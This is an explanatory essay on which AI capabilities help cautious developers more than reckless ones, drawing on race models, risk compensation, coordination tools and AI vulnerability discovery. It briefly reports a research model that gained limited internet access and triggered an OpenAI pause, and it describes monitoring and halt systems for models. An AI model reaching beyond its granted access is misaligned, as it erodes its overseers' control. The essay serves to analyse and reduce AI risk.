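# Which AI capabilities advantage cautious actors over reckless ones

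## What it means for a capability to favour the cautious

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have capabilities such as finding flaws in software, forecasting events, negotiating, checking computer programs and carrying out parts of scientific research. Most capabilities are useful to almost anyone, but researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask whether some are more useful to people who take care than to people who hurry. This matters because several companies and states are developing powerful AI at once, and a disaster that any one of them causes could harm everyone. If some capabilities make it easier to be careful, it may be worth getting those early.

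### Cautious and reckless actors

A cautious actor is a company, state or group that gives up some speed or advantage to lower the chance of a disaster that others would share. A reckless actor accepts a higher chance of such a disaster to gain speed or advantage. The difference is one of degree, and can be measured by how large a cut in risk an actor would require to accept a given delay. A laboratory that would accept a month's delay to cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is more cautious than one that would require a cut of five points. This assumes that developers can change the risk. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they can, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster.

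Actors can be reckless for different reasons. An indifferent actor puts little weight on harm to others. An optimistic one thinks that the month of delay would add almost no safety. An actor under competitive pressure may see the danger clearly but expect the month of delay to make it fall behind in a race, meaning a competition that rewards arriving first and in which safety work takes time or reduces performance. Observers disagree about which of these reasons matters most in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American developers as converging on the view that a slowdown may be necessary, though no single laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects that account. He thinks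 too many of the players want to race. The reason for recklessness affects which tools would help. A good forecast might correct optimism, and a way of checking on rivals might relieve competitive pressure, but neither does much about indifference.

The same company can move along the scale, as Anthropic did in 2026. Until February its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, included a pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gave the reason that a company acting alone might be unable to put the old policy's strictest safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's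 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company will delay its most capable models until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only if it has clear evidence that it leads and only while it believes its lead is significant. It also commits to matching its competitors' safety if all of them can make such an argument, and it keeps the option of pausing in other cases.

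In August, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Then on 30 November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January. It therefore seems better to use "cautious" and "reckless" to describe a company's conduct in a given situation than its lasting traits.

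There are few real figures for what an actor gives up to reach a given level of safety, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) supplies some. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when it published the account. Monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. An actor may recover some of what it gives up in other forms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay, though the rise is weak evidence about what the company lost in sales or position during the six-week delay.

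### Caution and slowness

Caution often takes time, but delay alone does not make a technology safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives two reasons for scaling up a new technology slowly. People can learn whether it is harmful, and they gain time to reduce the harm through new rules, safety research or remedies such as vaccines. The paper's model can include these remedies by letting a harmful technology become safe at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology spreads, so early repairs work at least as well as late ones. An actor who waits without learning or repairing anything, such as a laboratory that ships late because its teams are disorganised, gets neither benefit.

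Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a similar view of "pacing", the industry's word for holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match. Axios reports her argument that pacing means laboratories giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed period.

Caution sometimes requires speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Under the rules OpenAI set out in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alarm have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. A slow, disorganised company could not do either. So a tool that speeds up work can still suit a cautious actor, provided it speeds up checking as well as building.

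### Differential technological development

The idea of favouring some technologies over others for the sake of safety predates the current AI race. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. He proposed that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that bans are unreliable because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and for the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. People have more control over the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for instance, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

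In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg restates the principle in terms of relative timing and reviews past attempts to ban technologies. He found no ban that was completely effective, but bans can work where a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight.

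Technologies are hard to sort into dangerous and protective ones, as several cases in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) show. A missile shield is built for defence, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. A nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate is able to devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who withholds it from the other side. In 2002, Bostrom counted both surveillance and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth pursuing, because they could reduce many other risks. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default and suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective.

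Nielsen is unsure whether the category is clear enough to be useful, and advises independent and repeated evaluation of whatever people place in it. That seems right, and the missile shield suggests that such an evaluation should cover more than the technology. The shield's effect depends on who owns it, what that country's leaders intend and how the rival responds, none of which can be learned from a description of the shield.

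### Forethought's list of helpful applications

Forethought, a research group, applied Bostrom's idea to AI itself. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sorts promising applications into three clusters:

- Epistemic applications help people to see what is coming and to think clearly about it. Examples are forecasting tools, fact-checking systems and AI that helps with hard philosophical questions.
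- Coordination applications help groups to reach agreements and keep them. They include automated negotiation, tools that check compliance with treaties, and monitoring that detects dangerous activity without exposing private information.
- Risk-targeted applications address one particular danger, for example through automated research on AI safety, better information security or early detection of dangerous pathogens.

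The case for speeding up protective capabilities is that, when AI is improving quickly, a gain of a few months may be enough for one to arrive before the dangerous capability it counters. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours speeding up good tools over slowing down bad ones, because a single group can speed up a tool without asking anyone and few people will object. If one developer holds back a profitable technology, another is likely to step in.

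Forethought warns that some of the coordination tools in the list's middle cluster could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense, and that tools for making binding commitments could make extortionate threats more credible. Its later article, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, adds price-setting, crime rings and coup plots to the possible abuses, but also argues that better coordination would make it much more likely that AI developers could choose to be cautious. These claims are compatible because a conspiracy and a safety agreement both need people who can find each other, bargain in private and trust each other's promises. Forethought expects the balance between harm and benefit to depend on the details of how the tools are designed.

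### Favouring the cautious and lowering total risk

A capability favours the cautious if it reduces how much actors give up by being careful rather than hasty. Forethought chose its applications because they reduce danger, but a capability can do that without favouring the cautious. Early detection of a pandemic, for example, protects everybody and gives a careful AI laboratory no edge over a hasty one.

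A capability can favour the cautious even when it helps everyone, as a weather forecast can. Suppose that two captains carry oil between the same ports, and that a wreck would foul a harbour they both depend on. The careful captain sails only when she can put the chance of a wreck at 1 in 200 or lower. Without a forecast, she can be that confident on only four days in a season. The hurried captain makes ten crossings, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a wreck. Then both get a reliable forecast. She can now pick out nine safe days. He uses it to catch strong following winds and fit in an eleventh crossing, no safer than the others. Both have gained, but she now makes only two fewer crossings a season than he does, down from six.

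Total risk has still risen. The expected number of wrecks in a season was 4 × 0.005 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.22, and with the forecast it is 9 × 0.005 + 11 × 0.02 = 0.265. The average crossing is safer, but there are now twenty crossings instead of fourteen. If the ports had only fourteen cargoes to move, and the careful captain's five extra crossings replaced five of the hurried captain's, the expected number of wrecks would fall to 9 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.145. So a tool that favours the cautious is most likely to lower total risk when careful activity displaces reckless activity. AI development does not guarantee this, because a careful laboratory that can stay at the frontier may add to the number of laboratories there without displacing a reckless one.

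A capability can also reduce total risk without favouring the cautious. Stronger hulls that prevented half of all spills would halve the total risk, but the careful captain would still make four crossings to the hurried captain's ten. If insurers charged by risk, the hurried captain would get most of the savings.

### Four questions to ask of a capability

The captains' numbers are invented, and for real capabilities nobody has figures so tidy. Four questions can still do much of the sorting:

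1. Does the capability lower the price of caution by more than it raises the reward for speed?
2. Does it work better for those who have time to use it?
3. Does the gain survive when rivals have it too?
4. Who will adopt it first?

The same capability can easily reduce the resources that caution requires and increase the progress an actor gains by skipping it. Suppose that better AI cut the computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring from a fifth of the computing power being monitored to a twentieth. If the same AI also doubled the speed of research, a two-week pause would forfeit as much progress as a four-week pause did before. Risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk because an activity has become safer, is a further complication.

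Some tools favour cautious actors because they are of little use to anyone who won't wait for the results. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risks of its models, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Such evidence is most useful to a developer who holds back the next model until it arrives. A much faster test would shorten the delay that caution requires, but developers in a hurry could use it too, so the careful developer would lose some of its relative advantage even as the world became safer.

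Bostrom and Forethought describe capabilities whose benefits depend in different ways on whether rivals have them. Bostrom considered an advance neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless "responsible" countries make it and so gain superiority over potential enemies. That benefit lasts only while rivals lack the capability. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* gives the example of AI that identifies treaties and trades from which both sides gain. A country benefits when its rival has such a system too. It would therefore make sense to keep the first kind of capability from rivals but share the second.

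A capability that otherwise favours cautious actors may still help reckless ones more if they adopt it sooner. A tool may be well suited to a careful regulator, for example, but if the regulator is slow to buy it, hasty firms may have it two years earlier. In a fast race, those two years could decide the outcome. Forethought therefore recommends work on ease of use, reputation and the readiness of key institutions, since for some applications these limit adoption more than the underlying AI does.

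## Why safer technology and better information can speed up a race

When a technology becomes safer, people may use the extra safety to go faster, so the world does not always become safer. Better information can have a similar effect, because a company that learns its rival is close behind may cut corners to stay ahead. Economists and AI risk researchers have modelled both responses, and the points where their models disagree help show which capabilities would be useful to cautious actors.

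### Risk compensation without a rival

The hurried captain in the earlier example used a better forecast to fit in another crossing. That is risk compensation, and it needs no competitor. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, models it with a single AI laboratory. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. The laboratory then chooses a level of capability, C, in units such that each extra unit is worth the same to it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and grows with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the laboratory and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better life without AI would be than the catastrophe. The laboratory therefore maximises

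(C + k) · e^(−C/S).

It adds capability until the proportional gain from a little more, 1/(C + k), has fallen to the proportional loss in its chance of survival, 1/S. This happens at C = S − k, where the chance of survival is e^(−1 + k/S). With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
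| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 91% |

At S = 1 the technology is so dangerous that the laboratory leaves it alone, and nobody is harmed. Each improvement after that gives the laboratory more reason to proceed. By its own reckoning it gains every time, so it isn't making a mistake. But other people, who would share in a catastrophe but perhaps get little of the benefit, can end up worse off.

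In the last column, the laboratory gains nothing by going past a ceiling. Once it reaches that ceiling, extra safety work gives it no reason to go further, so the chance of survival recovers. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. After flying became common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain little from a more reckless one.

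At k = 0 and with no ceiling, the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If k is negative, meaning the laboratory thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, more safety work raises the chance of survival.

The evidence from outside AI is mixed. Trammell cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. He also cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where the evidence for a large effect is apparently especially strong. Many other studies, including follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no effect. Trammell suspects that some of them missed the effect because drivers take time to notice that their cars have become safer. Still, he expects riskier behavior to offset only part of the safety gain in most cases.

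The contrast between the racetrack and the road fits the model. A racing driver who goes slightly faster has a noticeably better chance of winning, whereas an ordinary driver only saves a few minutes. AI development looks more like the racetrack, but only if fear of disaster is holding the laboratories back. One reader of Trammell's post objected that laboratories were already going nearly as fast as they could, so safety work would simply make them safer. Trammell mostly agreed but thought there was a good chance that this would change, and the pauses and delays of 2026 suggest that it has begun to.

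If so, the kind of safety work matters. Trammell would favour work that improves the safety of a system its developer would deploy anyway, but does little for a more powerful system the developer is afraid to deploy. A general method that made every system safer would be more likely to lead the developer to deploy the more powerful system sooner.

### Safety advances among competitors

Competition gives developers a further reason to use safety improvements to move faster. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, has built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. Suppose everyone learns a cheaper way to make AI systems safe. Systems become less dangerous at any given level of performance, but each company can also reach higher performance at a risk it was already willing to accept, and it fears that its rivals will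 do so. The resulting push for performance can cancel the whole safety benefit. It can even raise total risk, though only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely in practice.

Safety advances help most when companies already run at their performance limit, the point beyond which more performance is too expensive. These companies can't trade the extra safety for more performance. A small advance may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones, because the careful companies have been holding back and have room to speed up. A large enough advance helps in either case, because it brings every company to the limit. The model leaves out the possibility that the advance moves the limit itself, for example by helping researchers build more capable systems.

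*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that making computing power cheaper can also reduce safety. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing for everyone lowers safety if the effort needed to make a system safe rises quickly enough with its performance. A subsidy for one developer usually raises overall safety if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, meaning that it believes safety is costly to achieve. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often lowers safety. A capability that strengthens a slightly more careful company may therefore not benefit everyone else.

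### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of AI races. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

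Armstrong and colleagues calculated what happens when no team can gain by changing its own choice, under three conditions. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
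|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that cannot tell where it stands has less reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. If all capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones, because the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader were any safer, the second team would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake.

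The second row shows that full information can also be safer than partial information when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities.

This model makes the strong assumption that the competitor with the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. It adds a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If two equally capable states start with full safety and one drops all its precautions, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% at a decisiveness of 1, and to nearly 100% at a decisiveness of 6.

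Information about rivals has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than having each state know only its own when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous above that. More decisive races are also more dangerous under most of the conditions they examined.

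They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. It had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it had a close rival. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had neglected. These cases show that information can change the pace of a race, but they are weaker evidence about danger, since neither shows how much safety the United States gave up.

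### Knowing whether a rival has sped up

Developers in these models choose once and cannot respond to one another. In practice, they watch one another for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing here means advancing only as fast as the threshold.

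What the firms do depends on how hazardous racing is:

- At low hazard, racing is the only stable outcome of the two. Either firm would gain by breaking away from a shared slow pace.
- At intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race.
- At high hazard, only pacing is stable. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while.

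One of their worked examples falls in the middle region. For each unit of initial profit, two evenly matched firms would earn 0.400 apiece if both paced forever and 0.345 if both raced forever, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns only 0.340. This shortfall of 0.005 from the racing payoff is enough to keep the race going.

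The boundaries between the regions are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.45 whenever the leader is beyond the threshold is below both, so the firms race. If safety moves at four fifths of their top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The same hazard is then above both, so only pacing is stable.

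Faster safety research therefore favours caution in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can raise the danger in Trammell's. Fudenberg and Koh assume no risk below the threshold, so firms can convert all the safety progress into speed and remain safe. The faster safety improves, the less speed cautious firms give up. In Trammell's model, every bit of extra capability adds some risk, and there is no obvious place to stop. Nobody knows which model fits AI better. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful one, pacing works only if firms start close enough to the threshold. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

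Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm keeps a new model secret for some time before release, it can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazard, the firms can sustain pacing only if the period of secrecy is short enough. At low hazard they cannot sustain it even without secrecy, and at high hazard they can sustain it however long the secrecy lasts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the period of secrecy.

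More transparency can also do harm, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels in between, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Detection has to become faster still before stopping early is stable again.

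These results conflict less with those of Armstrong and colleagues than they seem to. Actors may speed up when they learn how close a rival is, but they are less likely to break a shared pace if rivals would find out promptly and could respond. Because one inspection may reveal both a rival's progress and whether it has kept to the pace, a cautious actor would benefit most from a tool that could confirm a rival's restraint without disclosing the size of anyone's lead.

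### How much the contest matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three laboratories, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the prospects of all three, and finishing the race earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

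When the laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that limits all three laboratories at once and is set at the level best for them together. Under that rule, they spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk. If the rule may delay them by no more than a year, they finish in 30 months and the risk is 47%.

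The gap in risk between these outcomes has two causes. Each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to win the prize. The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap if Gan removes it from the model first, but only 39% if he removes it second. The average is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, that average falls to 44%, making the contest the smaller cause. So whether competition for first place causes most of the danger depends on how dangerous one thinks AI development is to begin with.

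The results also change sharply with how decisive the contest is. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If the contest is half as decisive, the head start multiplies those odds by about 1.6, the laboratories take 29 months, and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, the laboratories put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk is 81%.

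Risk compensation occurs here too, but it is only partial. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they respond by racing faster, it falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, the extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. This is why, in Gan's model, a scheme that audits safety without limiting speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, can lower the risk but does not slow the race.

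One careful laboratory reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

Many of these figures are inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the decisiveness of the contest to the level that would produce that behaviour. The 69 months follow from these choices and from further assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. If the race at full speed took less than about 13 months, no level of decisiveness would produce the assumed behaviour.

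### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people take more risks under competition. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology, and in every round chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent received 2.4 units and the opponent received 0.6, while two players who both chose Safe received 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

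Only players who won or tied risked losing everything for choosing Unsafe. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

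They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to turn to Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

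The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but little to the idea that falling behind causes it. It also leaves out the risk of a shared disaster, the most important feature of the models, because players who took risks endangered only their own winnings.

### One laboratory stopping alone

In one real case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause raises the question of whether rivals also slowed down, carried on as before or sped up to take advantage.

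Public information reveals little about whether rivals changed speed when OpenAI paused for eleven days in August. Models released in the following weeks would have come largely from work done before the pause. A better measure would be how much computing power each rival gave to capability research before, during and after the pause, but outsiders normally can't see this. Anthropic's stated reason for not joining the pause doesn't show whether Anthropic changed speed either.

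The September pause would be a poor test of the models in any case. In Gan's model, rivals partially slow down when a laboratory commits to lasting restraint. A rival that expects OpenAI to return within days has little reason to change its plans. Rivals could also reasonably think the reason for stopping did not apply to them, because the trigger was an incident in OpenAI's own systems.

### What would help a cautious actor

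Judging by the models, a capability can help cautious actors by making a win in the race less decisive, exposing cheating, or convincing competitors of a danger they share.

A race becomes less decisive when a lead is worth less, for instance because customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later. Helping laggards catch up while the winner still takes everything, by contrast, can produce the close races that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. Reducing the harm of losing has a similar effect to reducing the value of a lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and competitors regard those gifts as 40% as bad as a disaster. With e = 1, a leader with a 0.2 advantage would then choose a safety level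 of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

Exposing cheating helps when the hazard is in the middle range, where firms would pace themselves if they could trust their rivals to do the same. It doesn't change the behavior of firms that would rather race whatever their rivals do. Detection also has to be quick, and *Racing to Ruin* suggests that a modest improvement in it may be worse than no improvement.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, but a firm that greatly underestimates it may race where a better-informed firm would pace. A rival that cannot persuade it otherwise faces something close to a competitor that never stops. Credible evidence of danger could therefore turn a race into a coordination problem, or end it, but only if the evidence is alarming and both firms accept it. A tool that showed the danger to be smaller than people feared would encourage racing.

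Some of these findings are better supported than others. Greater decisiveness brings more danger both in Gan's calculations and in most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues examined, even though the models differ in many other respects. Safer technology and better information can each help or harm, depending on whether firms are holding back, how decisive the race is and how much firms trust each other. The specific numbers, including the fall in survival from 100% to 41%, the switch at a decisiveness of 6 and the 18 and 69 months, all rest on assumed parameters or functional forms. The most useful missing figure is probably the value of a month's lead to an AI company. Gan inferred it from an assumed speed of racing, and an estimate based on sales and market shares would be much better.

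## Finding and fixing software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking control of a computer. An exploit is a way to use a vulnerability. AI models can now find thousands of vulnerabilities, which helps both companies that want to repair their products and criminals who want to break into them.

A cautious actor might be a software maker that delays a release to test it, while a reckless one releases it before testing. Attackers belong to neither group, because they intend to cause harm. Whether better flaw-finding favours cautious makers therefore depends partly on how they fare against attackers who are trying to defeat their precautions.

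### Who pays for a flaw

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses when they fail. In cash-machine fraud, for example, a US bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer. British banks grew careless and fraud rose sharply. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, and suffered less fraud.

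Even people who bear some of the cost may rely on others to do the work. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts combine. If each landowner on an island builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, the lowest wall determines whether the island floods. When several defenders fire at a single missile, only the best shot counts. In the ordinary case, the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

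Hal Varian applied these cases to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). Suppose that each party gains v if the system works and pays c per unit of effort, with v and c varying between parties. Suppose also that the chance of the system working rises with total effort, but ever more slowly. Each party wants total effort to increase until the last unit raises that chance by only c/v. The party with the lowest c/v therefore wants the most effort, and once it has supplied that much, the others have no reason to add any and can free ride. The same happens when only the highest effort counts. When only the lowest effort counts, anything beyond what the least motivated party supplies is wasted, so the party with the highest c/v sets the level for everybody.

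Software involves all three cases. Anderson and Tyler Moore pointed out in 2006 that one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing depends on everyone's combined effort and good design may depend on one excellent architect. AI that finds flaws mostly adds to the total effort. It helps much less with the weak links, such as a volunteer with no time to write a fix or a hospital that never installs it.

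The split between those who benefit and those who do the work is especially wide in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Many companies depend on it, but Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that its maintainers often check and fix flaws unpaid. AI makes it easier for outsiders to send them reports, including wrong ones, and each plausible report takes a maintainer time to check.

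### More effort on both sides

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more in the same technology, the extra investment can favour attack at first and defence later. For example, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader of similar size can find a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border, and further growth on both sides no longer helps the invader. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the search for software flaws to follow the same pattern.

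An example adapted from Anderson's 2001 paper shows how. A product has a million flaws, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours will find about one flaw. A defender who spends 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only 1%. Now let AI multiply both sides' effort by the same factor, s. The attacker finds about s flaws, and each has a chance of e^(−s/100) of having escaped the defender. If the defender repairs everything it finds at once, the attacker is left with s · e^(−s/100) usable flaws:

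| Effort on both sides, relative to the start | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | fewer than 1 |

The attacker gains usable flaws until effort has grown a hundredfold, then loses almost all of them. That loss depends on the defender repairing the flaws it finds. If the defender can repair only a fifth of them, chosen at random, the attacker with a thousandfold effort still has about 800 usable flaws.

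The defender's advantage also depends on the supply of flaws running out. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that a defender will eventually block every attack on an AI system if the number of possible attacks is finite, each unsolved one has some minimum chance of being found in each round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each in a round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having blocked them all. If new kinds of attack keep appearing, the defender can eventually block each one without ever having blocked them all. Ordinary software under active development is more like this second case, since programmers add flaws as they add features.

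### From discovery to installation

After a defender finds a possible flaw, someone must triage it, which means reproducing it to make sure it is real, judging how serious it is and checking that nobody has already reported it. The finder then reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who write a fix (a patch), test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Every user then has to install the patch. To give users time to update, the finder by convention waits until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, before publishing the details.

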